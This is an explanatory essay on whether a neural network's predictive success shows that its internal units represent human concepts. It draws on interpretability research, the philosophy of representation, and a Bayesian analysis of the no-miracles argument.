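# Whether predictive success shows that a neural network's internal units match human concepts

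## Neural networks, prediction, and the claim that they learn human concepts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, by computing many simple weighted sums. Its builders choose the form of the sums and a procedure for adjusting the numbers in them, but they do not tell the program to look for fur or whiskers. Such networks now classify images, translate texts and write computer code. Many researchers infer from this success that a network must have formed the concepts people use for the same tasks. Some add that each concept is located in a particular unit, where a researcher can find and name it. Both inferences start from how well the outputs match the right answers, so assessing them requires knowing what training involves and which parts of the network it checks.

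### Units, layers and activations

InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, is a convenient example because people have since studied its internals closely. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including leopard and cheetah. Each photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 by 224 pixels.

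A unit is one computing element of the network. It multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function to get its activation. In InceptionV1, that function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, unit j has the total x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i + b_j and the activation y_j = max(0, x_j). A unit that receives 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −1.5 and a bias of 0.2, has a total of −0.3, so its activation is 0. If the second weight were −0.5, its activation would be 0.7.

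A network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the pixels, the output layer has one unit for each class, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. In an image network, a unit is usually a channel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a map of activations that are high wherever the channel's pattern fits. A final step converts the totals of the 1,000 output units into probabilities that add up to 1.

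### What training compares

Training starts from random weights, which give useless outputs, and improves them by comparing outputs with targets. For a photograph of a leopard the target is 1 for the leopard unit and 0 for the other 999. The loss condenses the mismatch into one number. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the standard training method widely known, used half the sum of the squared differences:

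E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)²

Here c indexes the training cases and j the output units, y is a unit's actual activation, and d is its desired activation. If the network outputs 0.7 for leopard, 0.2 for cheetah and 0.1 for jaguar, the leopard photograph adds ½(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.07 to the loss. Most classifiers today instead use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class, which also depends only on the outputs.

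The training method, back-propagation, calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes these slopes from the output layer backwards. For a hidden unit i, the slope is ∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j (∂E/∂x_j) w_ji, where the sum runs over the units j that i feeds. Training therefore changes the hidden units only through their effect on the outputs. The loss has no term for what a hidden unit should respond to, so two settings of the hidden layers that give the same outputs on every training photograph have the same loss.

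Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which favours some internal structures over others without specifying any concept. Engineers also trained InceptionV1 with two auxiliary output layers partway up, but compared these with the same class labels. Concept bottleneck models are an exception, since their designers train an inner layer against human labels for concepts chosen in advance. For ordinary networks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

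Hidden units can nevertheless learn distinctions that look familiar to people. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a small network on two identically structured family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and has-aunt, the network had to produce the person or people who completed the statement. Each person had a separate unit in the input and another in the output, so the data did not explicitly include anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also got the remaining four facts right.

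A second network in the same paper is harder to interpret in this way. It learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical about its middle, using two hidden units. When the row is symmetrical, both hidden units are off and the output unit is on. For any other row, one of the hidden units comes on and suppresses the output. The hidden units respond to an imbalance between the two halves, with the digits on each side weighted in the ratio 1:2:4. People can describe this imbalance after seeing the weights, but hardly anyone would have had the concept beforehand.

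### The best possible predictor

How good can the outputs get? Write X for the input and Y for the target. For any given photograph x there is a probability P(Y = y | X = x) that the right label is y, and with a blurred picture of a spotted cat it may be 0.7 for leopard and 0.3 for cheetah. If every mistake costs 1, the answer "leopard" costs 0.3 on average and "cheetah" costs 0.7. The best possible predictor, also known as the optimal or Bayes predictor, therefore picks the most probable class:

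f*(x) = argmax_y P(Y = y | X = x)

A different loss can change the best prediction. If calling a cheetah a leopard incurs three times the loss of the opposite mistake, "leopard" has an average loss of 0.9 and "cheetah" still 0.7, so "cheetah" is now the better choice. For a numerical target and squared error, the best prediction is the average value of Y given X. In general, one can derive the optimal predictor from P(Y | X) after choosing a loss, as the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*.

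The optimal predictor has a fixed value only where data occur, that is, for inputs with a positive probability (or, for continuous inputs, a positive density). If coloured static never appears among the photographs, two perfect predictors may give different answers for it. Freiesleben points out that some adversarial attacks, which alter an input to provoke a wrong answer, exploit regions where no data occur. The optimal predictor is also purely a relation between inputs and outputs, so P(Y | X) contains no information about how a network should arrange its hidden layers.

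Freiesleben finds that the standard theorems of statistical learning theory do not guarantee that training brings networks this flexible to this optimum, but he takes their practical record as good evidence that they come close in many settings.

### The four-step narrative

From performance of this kind, according to Freiesleben, large parts of the machine learning community reason their way to the interior of the network:

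1. Networks now do work that used to require a person, for instance sorting videos by what they show or writing text that reads as if a person had written it.
2. People rely on concepts for these tasks. They perceive objects in a picture and think of a text as following grammatical rules.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. These concepts sit in identifiable parts of the network, such as weights, units, channels or layers, depending on the architecture and on whom one asks.

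Researchers can largely observe what networks can do and how people do the same tasks. The claim that networks must share people's concepts is an inference, and it holds only if there is no other way to produce equally good outputs. The claim that single units hold these concepts could be false even if networks have them, because a concept might be spread across a whole layer. Freiesleben concludes that there is solid evidence that networks predict well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts, and weak evidence that single units hold them.

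In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) describe the hope behind the narrative: researchers train a network, use a technique that reveals which unit stands for which concept, and end up with a "fully transparent model" that does something like logical reasoning. They agree that this would be fantastic but doubt that it is true. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) discuss a related hope, that good internal representations, whether or not they resemble human ones, develop on their own as data and computing power grow. They call this representational optimism and say that people rarely state it outright. They argue against it with pairs of networks that produce the same picture by very different internal means.

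These are critics' reconstructions, and the proponents' own statements are more careful. Freiesleben counts Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who wrote *Zoom In* (2020), as perhaps the strongest advocates of the view that single units represent concepts. They examined the network InceptionV1 unit by unit and reported units for curves, a unit for dog heads in any pose, and a unit for cars that draws on earlier units for wheels and windows. After thousands of hours of this work, they concluded that the typical unit is understandable, or if not, that some direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer) is. They also proposed that analogous features (properties of the input that some part of a network responds to) form across models and tasks, though they called the evidence for this anecdotal. They labelled their main claims speculative, and they described a unit in the same network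 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A network could be full of features that people can understand but don't already have concepts for. Some of the units in *Zoom In* respond to smooth patterns on one side and fine detail on the other, probably a cue for the boundaries of objects against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated this feature, though they found it simple once they saw it.

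In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) start from a similar observation, that detectors for lamps, bicycle wheels or people appear in networks whose training never required them. They scored the units of several image networks against a catalogue of labelled visual concepts, and concluded that accurate classification neither guarantees units that people can interpret nor depends on them. Freiesleben cites their work as a source of the belief in concept-bearing units. They do report finding such units, but they do not claim that predictive success must produce them.

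Most research on network mechanisms still treats features as the basic components, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), but many researchers now look for them in directions across many units. Early work on image classifiers looked for single units, such as a "red" unit or a "vertical edge" unit. The 2026 survey by Barez and his co-authors drops the requirement that a concept be a human one, and defines it as a reusable piece of information that people may have no words for. Whether single units correspond to single concepts is still an open question, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) counts it among the fundamental questions of neuroscience and AI.

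### Explaining and checking a model by its parts

The answer matters to anyone who relies on names for parts of a network. Suppose a program tells its user that a photograph shows a leopard "because the spots unit was active". That explanation is correct only if the unit responds to spots and the output depends on it. Freiesleben warns that some methods already base explanations for end users on the assumption that units represent human concepts, and that if the assumption is faulty, the explanations will be too. Safety checks face a similar problem. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them differently, one from features that hold up in new conditions and the other from brittle shortcuts. An inspector who examines the models' internals to tell them apart needs accurate labels, because labelling a shortcut as a reliable feature would hide the difference.

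A unit's label can be misleading even when the unit covers nearly all of the labelled concept, because it may also respond to much else. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a test with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations through a new set of units, few of them active at a time. For each of 36 autoencoders and each of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the test compared the letter's tokens (words or pieces of words) with those covered by the best-matching unit. The two sets were roughly equal in only 5% of the 936 combinations. In 55%, the unit covered almost all of the letter's tokens, but its set was typically 2.7 times as large. The unit for b, for example, also covered getBean and listBox. These figures imply that about two thirds of what such a unit responds to falls outside the labelled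 concept.

Freiesleben argues that if networks that learn only to predict did arrive at human concepts, this would suggest that people also develop their concepts to solve prediction tasks. The philosopher W. V. Quine had instead supposed that people have an innate capacity for finding the natural kinds in the world.

Researchers mostly test a label with probes and ablation. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to read a chosen property, such as the presence of fur, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries information about fur, though the network may not use it. Ablation switches off part of a network, or replaces its activations with neutral reference values, to see how the output changes. One common measure is the share of performance lost. If a classifier recognises 80% of leopards when intact and 60% without a certain unit, it has lost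 a quarter of its performance.

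## What it means for part of a network to represent a human concept

Suppose a probe accurately predicts from one unit's activation whether an image shows a cat, but switching that unit off changes none of the network's outputs. Whether the unit represents cats depends on what "represent" means. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben starts instead from two functions of concepts.

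A person who has a concept can usually tell what it applies to. "Metro", for example, applies to the underground railways of Munich and London but not to a taxi. Having a concept also enables a person to do certain tasks. A child who has the concept of addition can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before, though she may have only part of the concept and make mistakes when a negative number appears. Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

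He then gives two conditions. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if both of these hold:

- Coactivation: U is active when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or changing U takes away or changes what C does in the prediction.

In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the variable m represents mass because a larger m gives a stronger predicted pull. U can be a variable, a parameter, a mathematical relation or a combination of these, so it need not be a single unit. Taken literally, the coactivation condition would be satisfied by a unit that is always on. A useful test therefore also checks that U is mostly inactive when C is absent, as the sorting role implies.

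Philosophers call the part that represents something the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". The forum post *What the hell is a representation anyway* recommends this distinction to people who study model internals, because they sometimes use "feature" to mean a property of the input and sometimes to mean an element of the model.

### Redundant units, spread-out concepts and foxes at dusk

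The unit in the opening example meets the coactivation condition but fails the functional role condition. Later layers may give it no weight, or a second unit may do the same job. Suppose units a and b are each 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, and the next layer computes min(1, a + b). For a cat, switching off either unit alone leaves the result at 1, while switching off both reduces it to 0. The pair represents "cat" by Freiesleben's conditions, although neither unit does so alone. So if ablating a single unit has no effect, the network can do without that unit but may still have the concept.

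A network can also represent a concept without having a unit for that concept alone. Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂. A cat in the picture adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second, while a car adds 1 and 2. A cat alone gives (2, 1), a car alone (1, 2), both together (3, 3), and an empty street (0, 0). Each unit responds to both cats and cars, but the combination 2u₁ − u₂ (the cat reading) is 3 whenever there is a cat and 0 otherwise, whether or not there is also a car. The combination 2u₂ − u₁ (the car reading) does the same for cars. If an experimenter subtracts the cat's contribution, (2, 1), the cat reading drops to 0 and the car reading stays correct. Switching off u₁ instead makes both readings wrong. A cat alone then gives (0, 1), so the cat reading is −1 and the car reading is 2. Here a direction meets both conditions for "cat" and no single unit does, since each is also active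 for cars alone.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a trained network often matches a simple algorithm only after a change of coordinates, such as a rotation of a layer's activations, so the vehicles of representation are generally neither individual neurons nor sets of them. Mallory adds in *Representation in LLMs* that a language model can have several kinds of vehicle at once. He includes directions as well as the distances between activations, which the model's attention heads (components that relate the tokens of a text to one another) compute and use.

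If a concept is spread too widely across a network, it no longer makes sense to say where it is located. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) considers the extreme case, in which every unit helps represent everything the network represents. Only the whole network could then represent anything, and changing one weight would change all of its representations. Ablating any unit would affect both "cat" and "car", so ablation could not separate them.

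Suppose a unit is active for cats and also for foxes at dusk. It may mean "cat" and be wrong about the foxes, or it may mean "cat or fox at dusk" and never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain state that dogs usually trigger. Correlation cannot settle which meaning is correct, because a label that lists every cause of the activation always fits best, and under that label no unit could misrepresent anything. Ablation does not settle it either, because switching the unit off affects the answers for both cats and foxes.

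Teleosemantics, one influential answer, holds that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to indicate. In the fox case, whether this settles what the unit represents depends on the training data. If the training photographs included foxes at dusk labeled "fox", the unit's response to them raised the loss, and training kept the unit because it helped with cats, so its responses to foxes are errors. If the photographs included no foxes at dusk, "cat" and "cat or fox at dusk" explain equally well why training kept the unit, so its training history doesn't determine which of the two it represents.

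A standard objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. Swampman's brain states work just like the original's, but on the classical theory they have no content because he has no evolutionary or personal history. As Landau and Keren report, the philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman would acquire content once he began to act and learn from feedback. Similarly, a trained network and a copy that arose by chance would give identical results on every probe and ablation, yet on the classical theory only the trained one would have content. Anyone who accepts that theory therefore needs the training records as well as the weights to determine what a network represents.

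Freiesleben's conditions resemble two of the criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed for language models in 2023: that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, and that the system uses this information for its task. Harding's third criterion, that the pattern can misrepresent, has no counterpart in Freiesleben's conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion as a diagnostic, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* keeps it and gives the example of a network that nearly implements an algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. Saying that the network misrepresents those inputs may help explain why it gives the wrong label. The fox case favours keeping some account of error, because without one a part can pass both of Freiesleben's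 tests and still have no settled content.

### Four claims about a successful network

People who say that a network "has learned the concept" may mean any of four things:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about X, so that a probe can predict X from them.
2. *Accuracy*: the network represents its subject accurately, meaning that the states behind its answers track the properties that make those answers right.
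3. *Human concepts*: its features match concepts that people use for the task.
4. *Single units*: individual units carry those concepts.

Activations often carry information about a concept without representing it accurately. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If snow appears mostly with one species, an activation that tracks snow carries information about the species, and a probe for the species would succeed. But the network's answers depend on the scenery and would be wrong for an animal photographed somewhere unusual. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a related finding, that the internal representations of the tested networks met several of Fodor's criteria for concepts but failed those that concern causality.

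The symmetry network of Rumelhart and his co-authors is accurate without using familiar concepts, because its hidden units track a weighted imbalance that is enough to give the right answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise a similar possibility for language models, that any content in their internal states may be partly or fully "alien" because their training differs so much from human learning. Under Freiesleben's definition, however, the weighted imbalance becomes a human concept as soon as someone reads the weights and explains it to a colleague. Claim 3 therefore has to refer to concepts that people already used for the task, or it would be true of every network that somebody managed to describe.

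The layer with cats and cars represents human concepts, but not in single units. Claim 3 is about what the network represents and claim 4 is about which parts of it carry that representation, so evidence for one claim may not affect the other.

The four claims build on one another only because they are defined that way here. Snow is a human concept, and a single unit might represent it in the network that gets wolves wrong. Finding a unit with a familiar label is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network represents its subject accurately.

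### Proxies, meanings and idealised models

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts, but thinks they have something that often functions like one. His standard for concepts is modest, and some animals meet it without language. Concepts must be fairly stable, open to revision, and combinable with one another. In an example he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and treats a third always as a threat. The first dog plausibly has separate representations of the individuals and the roles, and can recombine them.

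Boge defines a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks T, as something that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T but fails to do so in at least one task outside T. A proxy for "dog" may be enough to label ordinary photographs, but if nothing in the network links it to legs, fur and ears, it will fail at a new task that depends on those links. Boge suspects that the usual training, which minimises one fixed loss, is a poor way to build such links. People keep adding links to their concepts. A biology student's concept of epigenetics, for example, starts almost empty and fills up over a course. Boge grants that models with several kinds of input could make it easier to defend the claim that networks have real concepts.

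A proxy needs no identifiable location, and Boge thinks a system's performance can be reason enough to posit one. This standard is easy to meet, since he accepts, in reply to a referee, that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, whereas a network develops its own. The notion describes success on a test set well, but having a proxy doesn't assure success on the next task. People misapply their concepts too, so Boge distinguishes proxies from concepts by the kind of failure. He looks for missing links to other concepts or links to things that clearly lack meaning.

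Proxies can also work better than human concepts. A network may succeed by using features that generalise well but that nobody has a concept for. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. His leading example is AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 contest predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Earlier that year, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit said it was very difficult to work out what concepts AlphaFold2's predecessor, AlphaFold, was learning.

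Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is more willing to speak of concepts in networks, but distinguishes two parts of having a concept. One is its extension, the collection of things it applies to. The other is its meaning, which includes inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz sees some evidence that networks learn such relations. The scene classifiers that Bau and his co-authors studied developed an airplane detector while learning to recognise airfields and hangars, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to connect planes with those places.

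Researchers identify a concept through examples, but one set of examples fits many meanings. Räz notes that where a person sees a plane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange things in the set, so a probe trained to find "basketball" may have found "orange". Adding a traffic cone to the set would separate those two meanings, and Räz recommends synthetic images and combinations of methods for this purpose. Each addition rules out some rival meanings and leaves others, so the evidence supports a label only over the alternatives that researchers have tested.

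Duede thinks that much of the confusion comes from using "representation" in two senses. In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal, and networks trivially have those. In the relational sense, parts of a model correspond to parts of its subject. A linear regression corresponds closely to its subject, since nearly every variable stands for something observed. A lattice gas, which models a fluid on a grid in discrete time steps, has almost no such correspondence. It reproduces large-scale flow, but its grid is not a property of water. Duede places deep networks near the lattice gas because their inputs and outputs stand for real quantities, but nobody has good grounds to assume that their hidden units do.

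One of Duede's targets is a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that this assumes what it needs to show, that the layers represent chemical facts. His objection goes a little too far, because a grouping that matches the periodic table is some evidence of a correspondence. Showing that the predictions depend on the grouping would require intervening on it. Freiesleben's two conditions require both correspondence and dependence, since coactivation relates a part of the network to the world and functional role relates it to the output.

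### Whether networks represent anything at all

Several philosophers have recently questioned whether these networks represent anything in a demanding sense. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval asks whether scientists can use a network as they use other models, by reasoning about its parts to learn about the world. He thinks they cannot do this with generic networks, because a modeller normally decides which part of a model stands for which part of the subject, whereas a network's user runs the calculation and takes the answer. Sullivan had argued in 2023 that networks represent in the way that highly idealised toy models do. Kieval replies that networks lack the shared conventions for interpreting parts that toy models have.

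Probes and interventions do not persuade Kieval, because they aim to show what information a network uses, and that information may still give people nothing to reason with about the subject. His objection does not refute Freiesleben's two conditions, since a unit can meet both and still be of no use to a scientist. Kieval does allow that designers who build theoretical knowledge of the subject into the architecture have some justification for thinking that the trained network tracks real structure.

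It is also unclear what a network's internal representations are about. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference talk, starts from the mainstream view that an internal representation must have causal links to the world and a history of selection for carrying information about it. Networks mostly learn from texts and photographs that people made, so they may represent only how people represent things, and it is uncertain whether training is the right kind of selection. The talk finds it unpromising to apply existing theories unchanged and plausible to adjust them, though that work is unfinished. A wholly new theory might undermine the use of methods from cognitive science, such as ablation, on networks.

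Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indirect links are enough. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments, though they admit that a text-trained model differs in depending entirely on such links. As for selection, developers fine-tune chatbots (train them further) for factual accuracy, which favours internal states that help produce true answers because they track how the world is. A reader of their summary objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing. Another pointed to PID controllers, simple feedback devices that people also tune for success. The thermometer objection doesn't address their claim, since Coelho Mollo and Millière say outright that content does not entail understanding or a mind. The controller objection is harder to dismiss. One can accept that a controller has some minimal content, much as Boge accepts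 a proxy in the automatic door, but then showing that a network represents cats tells us less about how closely it resembles human thought than it seems to.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, taking the main theories of representation in turn. They claim that the models' internal states carry information, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. This result supports only the claim about information. As evidence that the states affect the output, Goldstein and Levinstein cite interventions. Coelho Mollo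 and Millière also cite evidence that board-game models encode positions in ways that causally affect their moves.

Mirrored structure needs the same caution because almost any structure maps onto many others, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. In one study he discusses, the pattern of similarities among a language model's activations for colour words modestly matched the pattern among the colours themselves. The match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of some other structure that does more to explain the model's behaviour. In his view, a correspondence gives a system's internal states content only if the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success. Neuroscientists have proposed that rats use such a correspondence to plan routes with place cells, neurons that are active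 in particular locations and whose connections mirror which places are adjacent.

Even a causal role may not be enough. *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's introduction to a 2026 special issue on representation in brains and AI, describes an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and William Ramsey. They hold that calling a brain state a "causal mediator", something that merely passes an effect along, often explains and predicts as much as calling it a representation. They want evidence of how later operations use the state. A unit that passes both of Freiesleben's tests for cats is at least a causal mediator, but by their standard an experimenter would still have to trace what later layers do with its activation to show that it represents cats.

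The most sweeping objection comes from *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in explaining meaning through the practice of giving and assessing reasons. On this view, representation depends on that practice, so a richer internal model brings a system no closer to meaning. Every representation leaves something out, and nothing in the system determines which omissions are correct. A loss function determines which errors count, but people choose the loss function. Still, the objection is about where meaning comes from and does not deny that representation occurs. Even if it is right, an experiment can settle whether a unit is active for cats and whether the network's answers change when that unit is removed.

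## The argument from predictive success to accurate representation

Philosophers of science have long argued that when a system keeps predicting new cases correctly, the best explanation is that it represents its subject accurately. This argument relies only on the system's outputs, whereas testing whether a unit affects a network's outputs requires access to its internals. For a neural network, the argument supports at most the claim that the network represents its subject accurately. Further argument is needed to show that it uses human concepts or that single units represent them.

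### Inference to the best explanation

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes hearing scratches in the wall and tiny footsteps at night, and finding his cheese gone. He infers that a mouse has moved in, although he hasn't seen one. He is using inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, points out that this reasoning is invalid if it concludes that the hypothesis is true, since the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false. He therefore weakens the conclusion to the claim that it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis tentatively. If van Fraassen later discovers that a rat took the cheese, his belief about the mouse was false, but it was reasonable until then.

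In 1975 Hilary Putnam applied the same pattern to science as a whole. He called scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". Researchers who study the mechanisms inside networks also draw on this no-miracles argument. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates two conclusions: that our best theories are approximately true, and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. A network's predictive success could support the matching conclusion that the network is accurate overall without supporting the conclusion that its separate parts stand for real things.

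Van Fraassen accepts the inference to the mouse but rejects the argument for realism. According to his constructive empiricism, science aims only at empirical adequacy, which a theory has if everything it implies about observable things is true. Mice are observable, so believing that the mouse hypothesis is true amounts to believing that it is empirically adequate, whereas the two beliefs differ for hypotheses about electrons. Musgrave argues that a constructive empiricist who accepts the best explanation merely as empirically adequate gives up the explanation. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it had rained" does not. Similarly, saying that a network predicts as if it represented proteins only describes its success again. Musgrave grants that his reply doesn't refute van Fraassen, who can decline to explain the success of science at all.

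### A version for AI systems

In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel asked whether anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for science must also accept one for AI. They tried to show only that the AI version is as good as the original, not that either argument is sound.

Most networks contain no sentences, so they can't be true or false in the ordinary way. Rowbottom and his co-authors therefore replaced truth with accuracy, which a map can also have. A network also contains no scientist who intends one thing to stand for another, so they relied on theories, such as teleosemantics, that explain how a state can represent something without anyone's intentions. And since nobody can pick out a single theory inside a network, they applied the argument to everything the system uses to get from inputs to outputs. Scientists' predictions also depend on more than one theory.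 When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the planet Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he used Newton's law of gravitation, but he also needed estimates of masses, a simplified model of the planets and several guesses about the unknown orbit.

Let S mean that a system is empirically successful, A that it accurately represents the subject of its task, and F that a certain fraction of the predictive AI systems used in science are successful. The argument then runs:

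- (a) P(S | A and F) is high.
- (b) P(S | not A, and F) is low.
- (c) Therefore P(A | S and F) is high.

AlphaFold 2, the system in Boge's example, illustrates both premises. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In the 2020 contest, its median error for a protein's backbone, measured against laboratory results, was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), while the runner-up's was 2.8. As premise (a) requires, we would expect such a result if AlphaFold 2 had learned accurate relations between sequences and shapes. According to premise (b), a system that got these relations systematically wrong, for instance by proposing geometrically impossible shapes, would hardly ever do so well. Both premises allow exceptions, since a system may reason badly from accurate representations or succeed despite inaccurate ones because it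 is lucky or the test is easy.

### How the base rate changes the conclusion

Even if predictive success is likely when a network's units match human concepts and unlikely when they don't, it doesn't follow that a successful network's units probably match. Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, and 1 person in 100 has it. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results, about 8%, belong to people who are ill. Concluding from a positive result that a person is probably ill is the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the disease is.

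Critics, including Colin Howson, have found the same mistake in the no-miracles argument for a single theory. Even when true theories usually succeed and false ones seldom do, most successful theories could be false if true ones are rare enough. A realist could add the premise that true theories are not so rare, but an opponent of realism would not accept it.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann avoid the problem by considering a whole domain of theories. Nobody can observe how many of them are true, but people can count how many succeed. Together with the two premises, that count fixes the base rate. Rowbottom and his co-authors use the same method for AI systems. Leaving out F, which every term here takes as given, the overall rate of success is a mixture:

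P(S) = P(S | A) P(A) + P(S | not A) (1 − P(A))

Solving for the base rate gives:

P(A) = (P(S) − P(S | not A)) / (P(S | A) − P(S | not A))

In one numerical example, an accurate system succeeds with probability 0.9, an inaccurate one succeeds with probability 0.1, and the overall probability of success is 0.3. The base rate of accurate systems is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a successful system is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. The argument can therefore work even in a domain where most systems fail.

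The result is very sensitive to the second premise, however. If inaccurate systems succeed with a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.1, the base rate falls to 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08, and the final probability falls to about 0.23. Most successful systems would then be inaccurate, even though inaccurate systems would still usually fail. The table keeps the other two figures at 0.9 and 0.3.

| Probability of success without accuracy | Share of all systems that are accurate | Share of successful systems that are accurate |
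|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The result also depends on which systems one counts. With 0.25 in the second premise, an overall success rate of 60% would raise the final figure from 0.23 to 0.81. Researchers are less likely to publish networks that failed, so a count of published systems would probably overstate the rate. Rowbottom and his co-authors don't estimate either conditional probability for AlphaFold 2. They find it natural to think that the first is high and the second low, but the table shows that in their example the second must be below 0.18 for accuracy to be more likely than not.

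### Success across many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical result about what a system must have learned if it achieves one kind of success. The result concerns an agent, meaning a system that acts to reach goals, in an environment with finitely many states. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of those probabilities.

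Goals can be sequences of steps, or choices between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, may either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem concerns an agent that can handle goals of up to n steps, and whose chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can recover each probability P with an error of at most:

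√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance (P = 0.5), a perfect agent (δ = 0) and goals of up to 51 steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.1. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success, this limit rises to 0.14. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. With the perfect agent and P = 0.01, it can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability.

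The proof uses goals that offer the agent two incompatible options. A competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. Suppose pressing a lever turns on a light with an unknown probability, and the agent can aim for either at most k lights in 50 presses or more than k. If it switches from one option to the other at around k = 15, the probability is about 0.3.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions because each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

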